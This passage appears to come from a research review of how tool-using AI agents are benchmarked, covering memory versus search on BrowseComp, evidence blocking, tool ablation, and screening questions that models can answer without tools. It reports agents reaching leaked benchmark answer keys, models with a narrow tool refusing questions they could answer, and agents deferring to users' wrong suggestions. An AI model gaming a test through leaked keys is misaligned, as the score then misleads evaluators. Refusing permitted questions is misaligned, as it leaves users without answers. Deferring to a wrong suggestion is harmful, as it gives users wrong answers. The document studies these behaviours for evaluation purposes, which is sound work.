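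Looking inside the model may eventually work better. Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier on measurements of which parts of a model affected its answers, to distinguish recall, shallow cues, guesswork and ordinary text that did not state a fact. It was 72–78% accurate, compared with 25% for chance. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is drawing on stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. This seriously limits their use for detecting errors but matters less here, because grading already shows which answers are right. The main obstacle is that outside researchers cannot inspect the internal states of closed models.

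### Which explanation fits which benchmark

No single test separates all three explanations, but together they make some explanations much more likely than others for a given type of benchmark.

| Type of benchmark | Likeliest source of right answers without the tool |
|---|---|
| Yes/no and two-option questions | Chance, with some memory |
| Private records with a few common values, such as the shop's | Common answers |
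| Multiple-choice questions about scientific papers, such as *AgentHop* | General knowledge and deduction for the strongest models |
| Questions based on Wikipedia, such as PopQA | Memory, or common answers for types such as countries and colours |
| Names, dates and numbers from public documents, such as MADQA's | Mostly memory |
| Outcomes of named drug programmes | Memory of the outcomes or knowledge of the biology |
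| BrowseComp | Memory and deduction |

For BrowseComp, this conclusion depends partly on how varied the answers are, because nobody appears to have published the score that guessing alone would get. If a fifth of the answers were years, and the most common year was correct for 5% of those questions, always guessing that year would add one percentage point to the score. Guessing a different year on each of four tries would add at most four points. Guessing would have to be implausibly successful to explain the 20–45% of questions that large open models get right in four tries.

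Separating memory from deduction is harder. On the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*, which depend on recent, obscure facts, every model scored below 2% without tools. If models could deduce most BrowseComp answers from the wording and general knowledge alone, they should have answered more of these too. Most of their correct answers on BrowseComp therefore probably depend on specific facts they have learned, even when they have to combine several of them.

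## Searching to confirm an answer the model already has

A no-tool run shows what a model can answer from memory, but not how it uses that memory when it can search. An agent that suspects the answer is Plastic Man might still work through the question's clues to find out which answer they support. Or it might search for "Plastic Man TV show episodes" and stop at the first page that supports its guess. In both cases, the log contains searches and a correct answer.

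*LiveBrowseComp* argues that agents mostly search for confirmation:

1. Agents can answer many of the questions without tools.
2. When they can search, most of their queries come from their own ideas and not from what they have read.
3. When search cannot return any supporting document, they do worse than with no tools at all.
4. Benchmark scores therefore partly measure what agents already know.

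Six large open models answered about 20–45% of BrowseComp-Plus questions in four tries without the search tool. If they also get those questions right with the tool, their scores include questions that did not require search, regardless of where their search queries came from. The evidence about queries and missing documents is needed only for the stronger claim that agents use search mainly to back up their own guesses and struggle when they have no good guess. That claim matters more to someone who wants an agent to find things that no model knows, but the evidence for it is weaker.

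### Blocking the evidence

Evidence blocking means leaving the search tool in place but removing the documents that support the right answer. BrowseComp-Plus makes this possible because Chen and colleagues gave its 830 questions a fixed collection of 100,195 documents with human-verified labels. According to *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), gold documents contain the final answer, while evidence documents include the gold ones and any that support an intermediate step, such as the staff page from West Bengal in the question about the bread-making paper.

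The average question has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of them gold, and about 76 "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help. Chen and colleagues collected the hard negatives by having GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries and taking the pages Google returned for each. A hard negative can therefore match one clue in the question well but be unrelated to the others.

For the blocked runs, *LiveBrowseComp* removed every evidence and gold document from the search index and left the hard negatives and irrelevant documents. The agents could search as usual but could not reach the internet any other way. A question counted as solved if any of four tries was right.

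| Model | No tools | Blocked search |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did worse with blocked search than with no search. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search to confirm their own hypotheses, since a robust agent would discount the useless results and keep a plausible answer.

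But an agent that kept its own answer whatever it read would have scored about the same with blocked search as without tools. The drop in scores shows that the search results, or the lack of useful ones, changed the agents' answers, which is evidence against stubborn reliance on memory.

Dropping an unsupported answer can also be sensible. Suppose a candidate answer has a 50% chance of being right, and a search normally finds support for 80% of right candidates and 10% of wrong ones. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the candidate is right falls to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about 18%. That would normally be a good reason to look for another answer, and it misled the agents here only because the researchers had removed the support for the right answers, which the agents could not have known.

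### How much of the fall is caution

The two conditions also used different prompts. The no-tool prompt encouraged guessing, while the default search prompt discouraged speculation and told agents to answer once they had enough information. *LiveBrowseComp* gives no separate prompt for the blocked runs, so they presumably used the ordinary search prompts. The Kimi models had their own search prompt and the two lowest blocked scores. Agents that reached the limit on steps or text got a further prompt asking for an answer based on the information gathered so far. An agent that stopped earlier and reported finding nothing got no credit, even if it could have given the right name.

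Part of the fall is therefore probably caution. The published scores do not show how much, because they count refusals and wrong answers alike.

Other experiments suggest that how often an agent declines to answer when evidence is missing depends heavily on the model. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions in each of three datasets. Its two search agents declined to answer 77% and 83% of the time on average, and gave unsupported wrong answers only 13% and 8% of the time. If the agents in *LiveBrowseComp* behaved like this, caution could explain most of their fall. But in *EchoSpec* (2026), every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the primary evidence was missing. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to search, which lowered its abstention rate on questions with missing evidence from 47% to between 3%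 and 14%.

*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a tool that reports finding nothing reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models generally abstained when they got this message, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. A direct instruction in the message worked better than an explanation, and a mild warning had no useful effect.

Misleading documents could explain the rest of the fall. *EchoSpec* added pages that repeated a rival answer. With eight of these pages, agents accepted that answer in 70–85% of the runs that never reached the primary evidence and in 25–34% of the runs that did. The hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus are less coordinated, but they were the most relevant pages left once the real evidence was gone.

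Two more runs would help separate these causes: blocked search with the prompt that demands a guess, and no tools with the prompt that discourages speculation. If agents with blocked search scored close to 26% when they had to guess, caution would explain most of the drop. If they still scored near 6%, the misleading documents would be the more likely cause.

Prompts can also bias the comparison in the other direction. The agent prompt in *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) begins with an instruction to answer "using tools, not memory". The no-tools version appears to keep this instruction and then adds that web search is disabled. A model that followed the instruction might withhold an answer it could have given from memory, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

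### When agents miss the evidence themselves

Agents often fail to find the supporting documents even when the collection includes them. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the full collection. On 366 questions, some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not. The agents that retrieved one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others.

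An agent that remembers an answer can search for it by name and is then likely to retrieve a gold document, so its remembered answers would be among the 73.8%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues therefore go too far in treating the 2.2% as a limit on how often agents answer from memory. They acknowledge that they cannot separate skill at writing queries from knowing what to look for. Their result does show that agents rarely give a right answer without having found a document for it, which fits the low scores in the blocked runs.

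### Where the queries come from

To find out what guided the searches, *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query first appeared. It called a query "model-originated" if the information appeared in the model's reasoning before any search result contained it. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

But a query can come from the model's own reasoning without the model knowing the answer. Liu, Zhu and colleagues describe a question whose answer is the state bird of Idaho, with clues such as the height of the capitol building and the year the governor married. Kimi K2.6 tried one state capital after another, including Austin, Olympia and Phoenix, and checked the clues until Idaho fitted. Queries like these would probably count as model-originated, although the agent had to search to find the right state. On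 another question, Kimi K2.6 made 90 searches, many of them to test its own wrong guesses, such as the game Animal Crossing, and never found the answer.

A more direct measure would be how often the correct answer appears in an agent's reasoning before it appears in any search result. The share of model-originated queries may also rise because an agent that gets nothing new from its results has only its own ideas to try next. In the runs that Liu, Zhu and colleagues studied, 77.5–93.6% of searches, depending on the agent, turned up no new supporting document.

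*LiveBrowseComp* also measured how often agents used supporting evidence after retrieving it, meaning that it appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2, 31.5% for Kimi K2.5, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5 and 24.7% for GLM 5.1. Agents may well be ignoring good evidence, but they also retrieve the same documents repeatedly and have little reason to discuss them each time. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that 20–29% of searches returned only evidence the agent had already retrieved. GLM 5.1 had the lowest usage rate but was the most accurate of their six agents, at 74.1%, so a low rate is poor evidence that an agent is searching badly.

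The number of turns agents take better supports the idea that they are confirming what they already know. On BrowseComp, agents finish a cluster of questions in very few turns. This cluster largely disappears on questions about recent, obscure facts, as one would expect if agents already suspected some of the answers.

### Tool calls that only confirm

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* looks at individual tool calls by two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop, enlarge or measure images. In one run, an agent asked to identify the material of a glove wrote code that only displayed the original picture again, and then answered. A model without tools got the same question right on its first try.

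A language model sorted the agents' tool calls by what they contributed, and people checked a random 40% of its labels. A call was redundant confirmation if its output mostly repeated what the agent already believed, and a genuine contribution if the agent used new and correct information from it. A call failed if it produced nothing usable. For DeepEyesV2, redundant confirmation made up 63.6% of calls on tasks that involve reading text in images, 56.6% on charts and 47.7% on mathematical reasoning. On photographs of real scenes, 63.7% of calls failed. Genuine contributions were most common in mathematical reasoning, at 40.4%.

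Even when tool calls contributed something, the models could often solve the question without them. DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of these questions without tools, and Thyme solved 79.4%. When DeepEyesV2 used a tool, this changed a wrong answer to a right one on 9.3% of questions and a right answer to a wrong one on 9.4%.

In the study, systems without tools also solved 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, and 96.0% of those that Thyme solved with tools. These figures somewhat overstate how well a single system does without tools, because they combine the results of the same agent with tools forbidden and a separate model that the researchers had trained to reason without tools. The results for each benchmark imply that DeepEyesV2 alone, without tools, solved about 85% of the questions it had solved with them. On TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, the share was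 only 54%.

These agents can see the whole image with or without the tool, so the tool mostly helps them look at it more closely. A search engine can supply facts the model has never seen, so redundant calls are probably less common in search.

### When the tool contradicts the model's memory

An agent that searches only to confirm an answer it already has might ignore a tool result that contradicts it. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 questions about finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returned a made-up value that contradicted what a model was likely to have learned in training. For example, a stock-price tool might return $247.83 when the training data suggested about $180, so an answer of $180 would show that the model had ignored the tool.

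Of the 19 models in the main comparison, 17 ignored the returned value on 0.7% to 5.5% of the questions. The other two, both older Llama 3.1 models, ignored it on 11.2% and 30.4%. These figures include empty and vague answers, so they probably overstate how often a remembered value replaced the returned one. Soni does not claim to know where the wrong values came from.

Much more often, on 12–29% of the questions, models made no valid tool call at all. So a model's memory may matter more when it decides whether to look something up than after it has read the result.

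Finance was the hardest field. The median model ignored the result on 12.2% of finance questions and 0.7% of cybersecurity questions, according to a strict automatic check that can mark correct paraphrases as wrong. Models may have stronger priors about share prices and company valuations than about software vulnerabilities.

The low rates may partly reflect the instructions. The finance prompt calls the tool's output "ground truth" and forbids the model from substituting a remembered value. The test is also easier than web search in one respect, because the tool returns a single clear value. A search agent chooses its own queries and can avoid contradictory evidence by never looking for it.

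### Proposing and checking as a good way to search

The main objection to calling all this a failure is that skilled human researchers also propose an answer and then check it. A historian who finds an unsigned letter may suspect an author from the style, then look up where that person was living when it was written. A historian who ignored what they knew about the author's style would be slower and no more reliable. BrowseComp questions suit the same approach because their answers are hard to find but easy to check.

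Psychologists have long debated whether testing one's own hypothesis is a sign of bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" might try 8, 10, 12 and learn that it fits. But the real rule was any increasing sequence, so every test of this kind would fit and never reveal the mistake. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which gives language models similar games, a high share of such confirming tests strongly predicted failure.

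Those games are designed so that confirming tests are nearly useless. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that a confirming test can disprove a hypothesis when the true rule is narrower than the suspected one. Search questions are often closer to this case, because a wrong candidate usually fails at least one clue. If an agent suspects a certain author and looks up where the author studied, the page may well rule that author out.

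Results on real search questions are mixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that GLM 5.1 tended to settle on a candidate early and verify it, while Kimi K2.6 tried many candidates. GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 questions that Kimi K2.6 got wrong, and the reverse happened on 68. But on the Idaho question, GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighbouring country, settled on the Indian state of Uttarakhand, explained away every remaining clue that did not fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird.

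Searching from a hypothesis is not a fault in itself, and a user who only wants the right answer has no reason to mind. But the benchmark score is still a poor measure of how well an agent finds things it does not know. Similarly, timing a historian who knows the period well would be a poor way to estimate how quickly a newcomer could identify the author.

### Telling a good check from agreement with oneself

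When an agent's first candidate answer is right, a careful check and a careless one would both confirm it, so testing how carefully the agent checks requires cases where that candidate is wrong. *FALCA* (2026) claims that agents keep looking for support for an early candidate and rarely try to disprove it. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tests how agents handle a wrong candidate, using small collections of invented documents about fictional people and events so that no model could already know the answers.

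In the main comparison, the agents got either a question alone or the question with a statement that the user believed a particular wrong answer but was not sure and wanted them to check. The documents included equal support for the wrong answer and the right one. Each agent had eight tool calls to search and open documents.

| Model | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | Where the check mainly failed |
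|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | Searches returned less opposing evidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | Searches returned less opposing evidence |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | Agent left opposing evidence unopened |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | Agent opened it but still answered wrongly |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | Agent opened it but still answered wrongly |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | Agent opened it but still answered wrongly |
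| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 | none detected | |

Only some agents can check a suggested answer without being drawn to it. Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised accuracy by 23.0 points for Qwen3-Next and 30.1 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often after this instruction but became 10.5 points less accurate, so reading opposing evidence more often is not enough to show that an agent checks answers well.

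These results may reflect deference to users more than the influence of memory. When the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The worlds were also fictional, so those hypotheses were guesses, and a model might hold on to a real memory more firmly.

A more direct test on BrowseComp would record each agent's best answer before its first search and compare it with the final answer. Suppose the first answer is right on 30 of 100 questions. An agent that checks its answers well might keep 28 of those and correct 40 of the 70 wrong ones, for a score of 68%. An agent that searches only to confirm its first answer might keep all 30 but correct only 5 of the wrong ones, for a score of 35%. The corrected answers are the part of the score that the agent could not have produced from memory alone.

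## What else is lost when a tool is removed

Tool lift measures how much worse an agent does when it loses a tool and gets nothing in its place. It can be a very poor measure of how good the tool is or how many questions need it, though people often read it as one or the other. Lift can be large for a tool that does its job poorly and close to zero for one that an agent uses thousands of times.

### Tools that also show the agent its surroundings

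*What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that answers questions by writing database queries in SQL. The agent works with a list of business terms, each linked to a table and column in the database. It has three tools. The first lists the terms but not the table and column names. The second, a translator, turns a structured request in those terms into SQL and returns the SQL with a few sample rows. The third runs the agent's final query and ends the task.

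The prompt forbids the agent to look up names in the database's own catalogue, so it can see them only in the translator's SQL. Removing the translator therefore hides the names too. To separate the two losses, Khoeurn and colleagues compared three set-ups:

- A is the full system, with the translator.
- C is the ablation, meaning that they removed the translator and put nothing in its place. The prompt asks the agent to infer the names.
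- S replaces the translator with a read-only lookup, which gives the table and column behind each business term but writes no SQL.

If SR is the success rate, the lift splits into two parts:

SR(A) − SR(C) = [SR(A) − SR(S)] + [SR(S) − SR(C)]

SR(S) cancels out, so the equation is true for any S, but it is informative only if S shows the agent the same things as A. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this by counting the relevant column names the agent had seen before its final query. On the tasks that used BigQuery, Google's cloud database, the average was 13.6 with the translator and 13.7 with the lookup. Because these averages are so close, the first bracket measures what the translator adds beyond the names, and the second measures the value of seeing them.

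| Model and database | Translator (A) | Lookup (S) | Neither (C) | Lift (A − C) | Translator's part (A − S) | Names' part (S − C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with coded names | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |

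On the 197 BigQuery tasks, Gemini's lift of 6.6 points could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), but it combined two much larger effects. Seeing the names raised the score by 24.9 points, while having the translator instead of the lookup lowered it by 18.3. Qwen3.5-27B's much larger lift of 35.4 points would persuade most builders to keep the translator, yet the model scored 12.9 points higher with the lookup. The lookup beat the translator in all eight combinations of model and database that Khoeurn and colleagues tried, and the difference was statistically significant in six.

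The translator did so much harm because it could not express every query. It could join only tables with a direct link, and it failed on 67 of the 436 business metrics in the BigQuery tasks. Agents called it and then usually wrote the final query themselves. One task, which required three tables, asked which port in a certain region lay most often within the winds of named tropical storms. The translator revealed the hurricane table, rejected the next request, and then silently dropped the part of a third request about US states. The agent tried to read the catalogue through the tool that runs the final query, which ended the task. With the lookup, the agent requested seven terms at once and wrote the query correctly. It solved this task in all three runs with the lookup and in none of the three with the translator.

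The 18.3 points apply only to this translator, since a better one might well have helped. They also include failures that have little to do with translation. On SQLite, Gemini sometimes sent its requests in a format the software could not read. Without those runs, the translator lowers the score by about 5.3 points instead of 8.4.

#### Names that the agent could guess

Without the translator or the lookup, Gemini still completed 76.8% of the SQLite tasks. The databases are public, so it may have remembered some of the names from training. It could also infer many of them, because a business term such as "Album__albumId" stood for the column "AlbumId".

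To rule out both, Khoeurn and colleagues copied all 30 SQLite databases and replaced every table and column name in the copies with a meaningless code, such as "t_8e107". They left the data and the business terms unchanged and updated the links between terms and columns. Success without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, while success with the translator or the lookup fell by only one point. Most of the earlier success without the translator had therefore come from inferring or recalling conventional names.

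Even the remaining 22.2% depended on leaked codes. Some descriptions of the business terms contained sample SQL that the researchers had updated with the new codes, so the agent could read them there. On the 24 tasks where no such code was visible, it failed in all 72 runs. In an earlier version of the test, where the descriptions still used the old names, it completed no tasks.

Replacing the names with codes raised the lift from 3.2 to 56.8 points because the agent could no longer guess what the translator would have shown it. The translator was still 8.4 points worse than the lookup. This control cannot show whether the agent had inferred the names or recalled them from training, since the codes prevent both. A private database with conventional names would separate the two, because a model could infer its names but could not have learned them in training.

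### Tools that stand in for each other

A tool's lift can also be small because another tool does the same job. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal et al., 2026) tested this on 341 tasks in advanced mathematics. The agent receives a theorem and an ordinary written proof, and has to write a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. It usually also has to build missing definitions and intermediate results.

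The agent can check its work with a scratchpad, which runs fragments of Lean code, and a build tool, which compiles the whole submission and reports any errors. It can also search Lean's mathematical library and read and edit files. Arnal and colleagues removed these tools separately and together on a fixed set of 72 tasks.

| Tools available | Solved by Gemini 3.7 Flash | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol |
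|---|---|---|
| All (three runs) | 36–38 | 43–44 |
| All except the scratchpad | 36 | 45 |
| All except library search | 35 | 44 |
| All except the build tool | 24 | 39 |
| All except the scratchpad and the build tool | 1 | 4 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

Removing the scratchpad alone changed little, but the models solved almost no tasks without both the scratchpad and the build tool, their two ways of checking a proof. GPT-5.6 Sol solved as many tasks without the scratchpad as with it, about 4 fewer without the build tool, and about 39 fewer without both. Someone who tested the tools one at a time would conclude that this model hardly needed to check its proofs. Gemini depended more on the build tool, so the two tools were only partial substitutes. Arnal and colleagues ran each reduced set of tools once, but chance is unlikely to explain the large drop, because 69 of the 72 tasks had the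 same result in all three runs of each model with the full set of tools.

In the logs, agents made up for a missing tool by using the others more. Without the build tool, GPT-5.6 Sol recreated the build command in the scratchpad on 26 of the 72 tasks. Without library search, its median number of file reads per run rose from about 7 to 55. Such substitutes can be expensive. On tasks that Gemini solved both with and without the scratchpad, its median spending was about 1.8 times as high without it. How often an agent uses a tool is also a poor guide to lift, since Gemini had called the scratchpad 33,209 times in its 216 full runs.

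A model's memory can also replace a source of information. Arnal and colleagues removed the textbook extracts from all 341 tasks but left the formal statements. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the extracts and 200 without them, although it had consulted them in nearly every run where they were available. Arnal and colleagues attribute the small difference to the model's strong knowledge of mathematics. The extracts did matter on a few tasks. For example, Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, a result about counting the zeros of complex functions, only when it could follow the book's plan.

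Removing every tool can also take away the chance to revise an answer over many turns. In another test, the models had to write the whole proof in a single reply, without tools. On the 230 tasks with one gap to fill, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6, compared with 163 when it worked as an agent. The lost chance to revise may explain part of that difference.

### When having a tool lowers accuracy

The score with the tool can be misleading too, because some models answer fewer questions correctly when a tool is merely available. The September 2026 study *When Tools Get in the Way* tested this on the 500 questions in its pairs that needed only memory. Six models answered them once without tools and once with a related but useless tool available, such as a currency converter for the question about the euro's currency code. The prompts did not tell the models whether to use the tool. Overall, the share of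 correct answers fell from 98.2% without tools to 63.5% with the useless tool available.

| Model | Right without a tool | Right with a useless tool | Called the tool | Right after an added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
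| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |

Unnecessary calls explain only part of the fall. Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool on fewer than 8% of the questions. It could identify an anemometer without a tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some models seem to treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. The last column supports this explanation. It shows results after the researchers told the models that the tools were optional and did not restrict what they could answer.

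The instruction also made GPT-OSS 20B call the tool less often on the question in each pair that did need it, from 94.4% of the time to 72.4%, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may be less affected. Each model answered each question only once per condition.

In the study, the useless tool turned 1,056 of the 2,945 right answers (about 36%) into wrong ones. On a benchmark that mixes both kinds of question, such losses can hide much of what a tool contributes unless researchers compare the runs question by question.

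#### The tool-use tax

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, looked for the stage at which such losses occur. They gave three fairly small or older models a calculator for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and added distracting text to many of the problems. They then moved in steps from plain reasoning to full tool use. For GPT-4.1-mini, the results were:

1. With plain step-by-step reasoning and no tool, it got 90.7% right.
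2. With a prompt in the format used for tool calls, but still no tool, it got 86.8% right.
3. With a dummy calculator that returned nothing useful, it got 48.8% right.
4. With a working calculator, it got 76.6% right.

The model scored 27.8 points higher with the working calculator than with the dummy, but 14.1 points lower than with plain reasoning. The two Qwen models also did better without the calculator, by 15.6 and 33.4 points. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure itself a "tool-use tax".

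Whether the calculator looks useful depends on the baseline. With the working calculator, GPT-4.1-mini solved 780 problems that it had failed with the dummy, but it could solve 95.4% of these by plain reasoning. The dummy probably hurt performance somewhat, since a model may waste effort on a tool that never works. This would exaggerate both the tax and the working calculator's gain over the dummy, but it would not affect the 14.1-point loss.

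The distracting text doesn't seem to be the main cause, because the gap between plain reasoning and tool use was slightly wider on the base versions of the problems than on average. The type of task mattered much more. On HotpotQA questions, where the tools searched and read the supplied text, the models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

Many of the arithmetic errors occurred because the agent stopped before finishing the calculation. Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to decide when the agent should continue, which raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a separate set of problems from 50.6% to 69.1%. Having the model also review its work raised accuracy to 74.9%. The negative lifts in *AgentHop* had different causes, as agents there ran out of tokens or never read the papers. In both cases, a better set-up could change the lift even if the questions stayed the same.

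### Questions that need search only because the answer key is online

A leaked answer key can also inflate the tool lift. If a study site has posted an exam question with its answer, an agent may fail without search and succeed with search only because it found that answer.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened to Tongyi Deep Research on six medical benchmarks. They recorded when its search results pointed to benchmark material, when it opened a page that contained the question, and when the page also gave the answer. The agent found the answers to about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams, and to 8% of those in the medical parts of MMLU. On each of the other four benchmarks, it found between 1% and 3%.

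Finding a question without its answer did not reliably help. On MedMCQA, the agent answered about 95% of questions correctly when it found the answer, but only 62% when it found just the question.

Wang and colleagues report that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE. The 4% appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy, 24.8%, and its accuracy on questions for which no benchmark material turned up, 20.8%. This difference is weak evidence of inflation because the two figures cover different sets of questions. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers could have added at most 2 points.

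Leaked answers may have had a larger effect on MedMCQA, where search raised the agent's accuracy from 72.5% to 87.3%. They added about 2.5 points of that 14.8-point gain if the agent would have done as well on the leaked questions without them as it did on the rest, or about 5.4 points if it would have done only as well as it did without search.

Frequent leaks do not always raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it got 97% right without search, so leaks could add at most three points. With search, it got 99% right.

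Leaks also affect BrowseComp, despite its encryption. Pang and colleagues searched the agents' logs for attempts to reach benchmark material and had a language model confirm that the returned content matched the question. They then blocked known dataset pages and web addresses containing benchmark names, filtered the search queries and results, and restricted access to local files.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Right in those runs, before and after blocking | Overall score, before and after blocking |
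|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |

Blocking widened the gap between the last two of these five agents from 0.8 points to 5.8 but did not change the order of the five. It also put Agents-A1 behind Pang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter agent, which scored 61.6%. Agents-A1 still answered almost half of the affected questions correctly after blocking, so counting every leaked question as a false success would overcorrect. A March update to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 also lowered the model's BrowseComp scores by about a quarter of a point because the model had reached some answers by unintended routes.

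To identify which questions depend on a leak, evaluators need a third run with search available but the answer key blocked. Unlike evidence blocking, this leaves the genuine evidence in place. If an agent gets a question right with open search but wrong both without search and with the key blocked, the leak probably supplied the answer. Evaluators need to repeat each run to rule out chance.

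## Screening out questions that models answer unaided

A no-tool screen drops a question from a benchmark if a model answers it correctly without the tool. Builders use it before release so that fewer questions allow shortcut answers. The screen relies on ordinary no-tool runs, but luck and answer habits are a bigger problem because the builder needs a result for each question, not just a total score.

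### Setting the rule

Benchmark builders have to choose the screening models, the number of tries, how many tries must be correct before they remove a question, and whether a model may decline to answer. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that assist scientists, uses a lenient rule that drops a multiple-choice question only if both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 answer it correctly. A question stays in if only one of them does.

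*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests whether agents can reason over long case files about crimes, medical incidents and financial fraud. GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried all 1,604 questions without the files and were allowed to abstain. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that at least two of the three models got right. The case files are invented, so the models must have guessed those answers or worked them out from the wording. Because the models could abstain, the filter may have missed questions that they would have got right if they had to answer.

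A question can pass a no-tool screen and still be easy to search for. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) uses the screen as the first of five checks on search questions. The second check drops questions that an agent could answer by pasting the whole question into a search engine.

### ToolGate, step by step

In *ToolGate*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that automatically writes and tests questions, screening out those that models can answer without tools. The questions are about FEniCSx, open-source software for solving the equations that describe things like heat flow. One question gives formulas for deforming a 17 × 14 mesh and asks for a number, to six decimal places, calculated from the solution of an equation on that mesh. The options range from 0.058996 to 0.061291, and the answer is 0.060723. A short program can compute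 it, but doing so by hand would take a very long time.

The pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-5.5 writes a question, four options, a proposed answer and a script that computes it with FEniCSx.
2. A checker runs the script and drops the question if the result differs from the proposed answer.
3. Models without the software see the question three times, with the options in a new random order each time. If a model is right at least twice, the question goes.
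4. An agent with the software has to solve the question within five minutes.

The last step matters because a no-tool screen would also keep broken or unclear questions, so failure without the tool is weak evidence by itself that a question requires the tool.

| Stage | Questions in | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script reproduces the answer | 500 | 22 | 478 |
| GPT-5.4 without software, reasoning off | 478 | 127 | 351 |
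| Claude Opus 4.8 without software | 351 | 95 | 256 |
| GPT-5.5 without software, medium reasoning | 256 | 121 | 135 |
| GPT-5.5 agent with software | 135 | 5 | 130 |
| Exact duplicates | 130 | 2 | 128 |

GPT-5.5 was told to make these questions depend on the software when it wrote them, but models without the software solved 343 of the 478 that passed the first check. Of the 256 questions that reached the third screen, GPT-5.5 solved 49 with reasoning switched off and 121 at medium reasoning. A builder who screened only with reasoning switched off would have kept many questions that a model can work out.

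A question can pass every step and still have a wrong answer key. A later audit found that 97 of the 130 questions were affected by the same mistake in how the scripts handled FEniCSx's data, and it could not settle five more. No-tool screens may even favour questions with wrong keys, because a model that works out the true value is marked wrong and the question passes as hard. The agent in the last step probably made the same mistake as the scripts, since it agreed with the key.

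### How answer habits distort difficulty

ToolGate's first screen kept the answer options in the order GPT-5.5 wrote them. GPT-5.5 had put the right answer at C in 43.9% of the questions, and GPT-5.4, the screening model, chose C in 66% of its calls. GPT-5.4 was right 86.0% of the time when the answer was C and 29.4% of the time otherwise.

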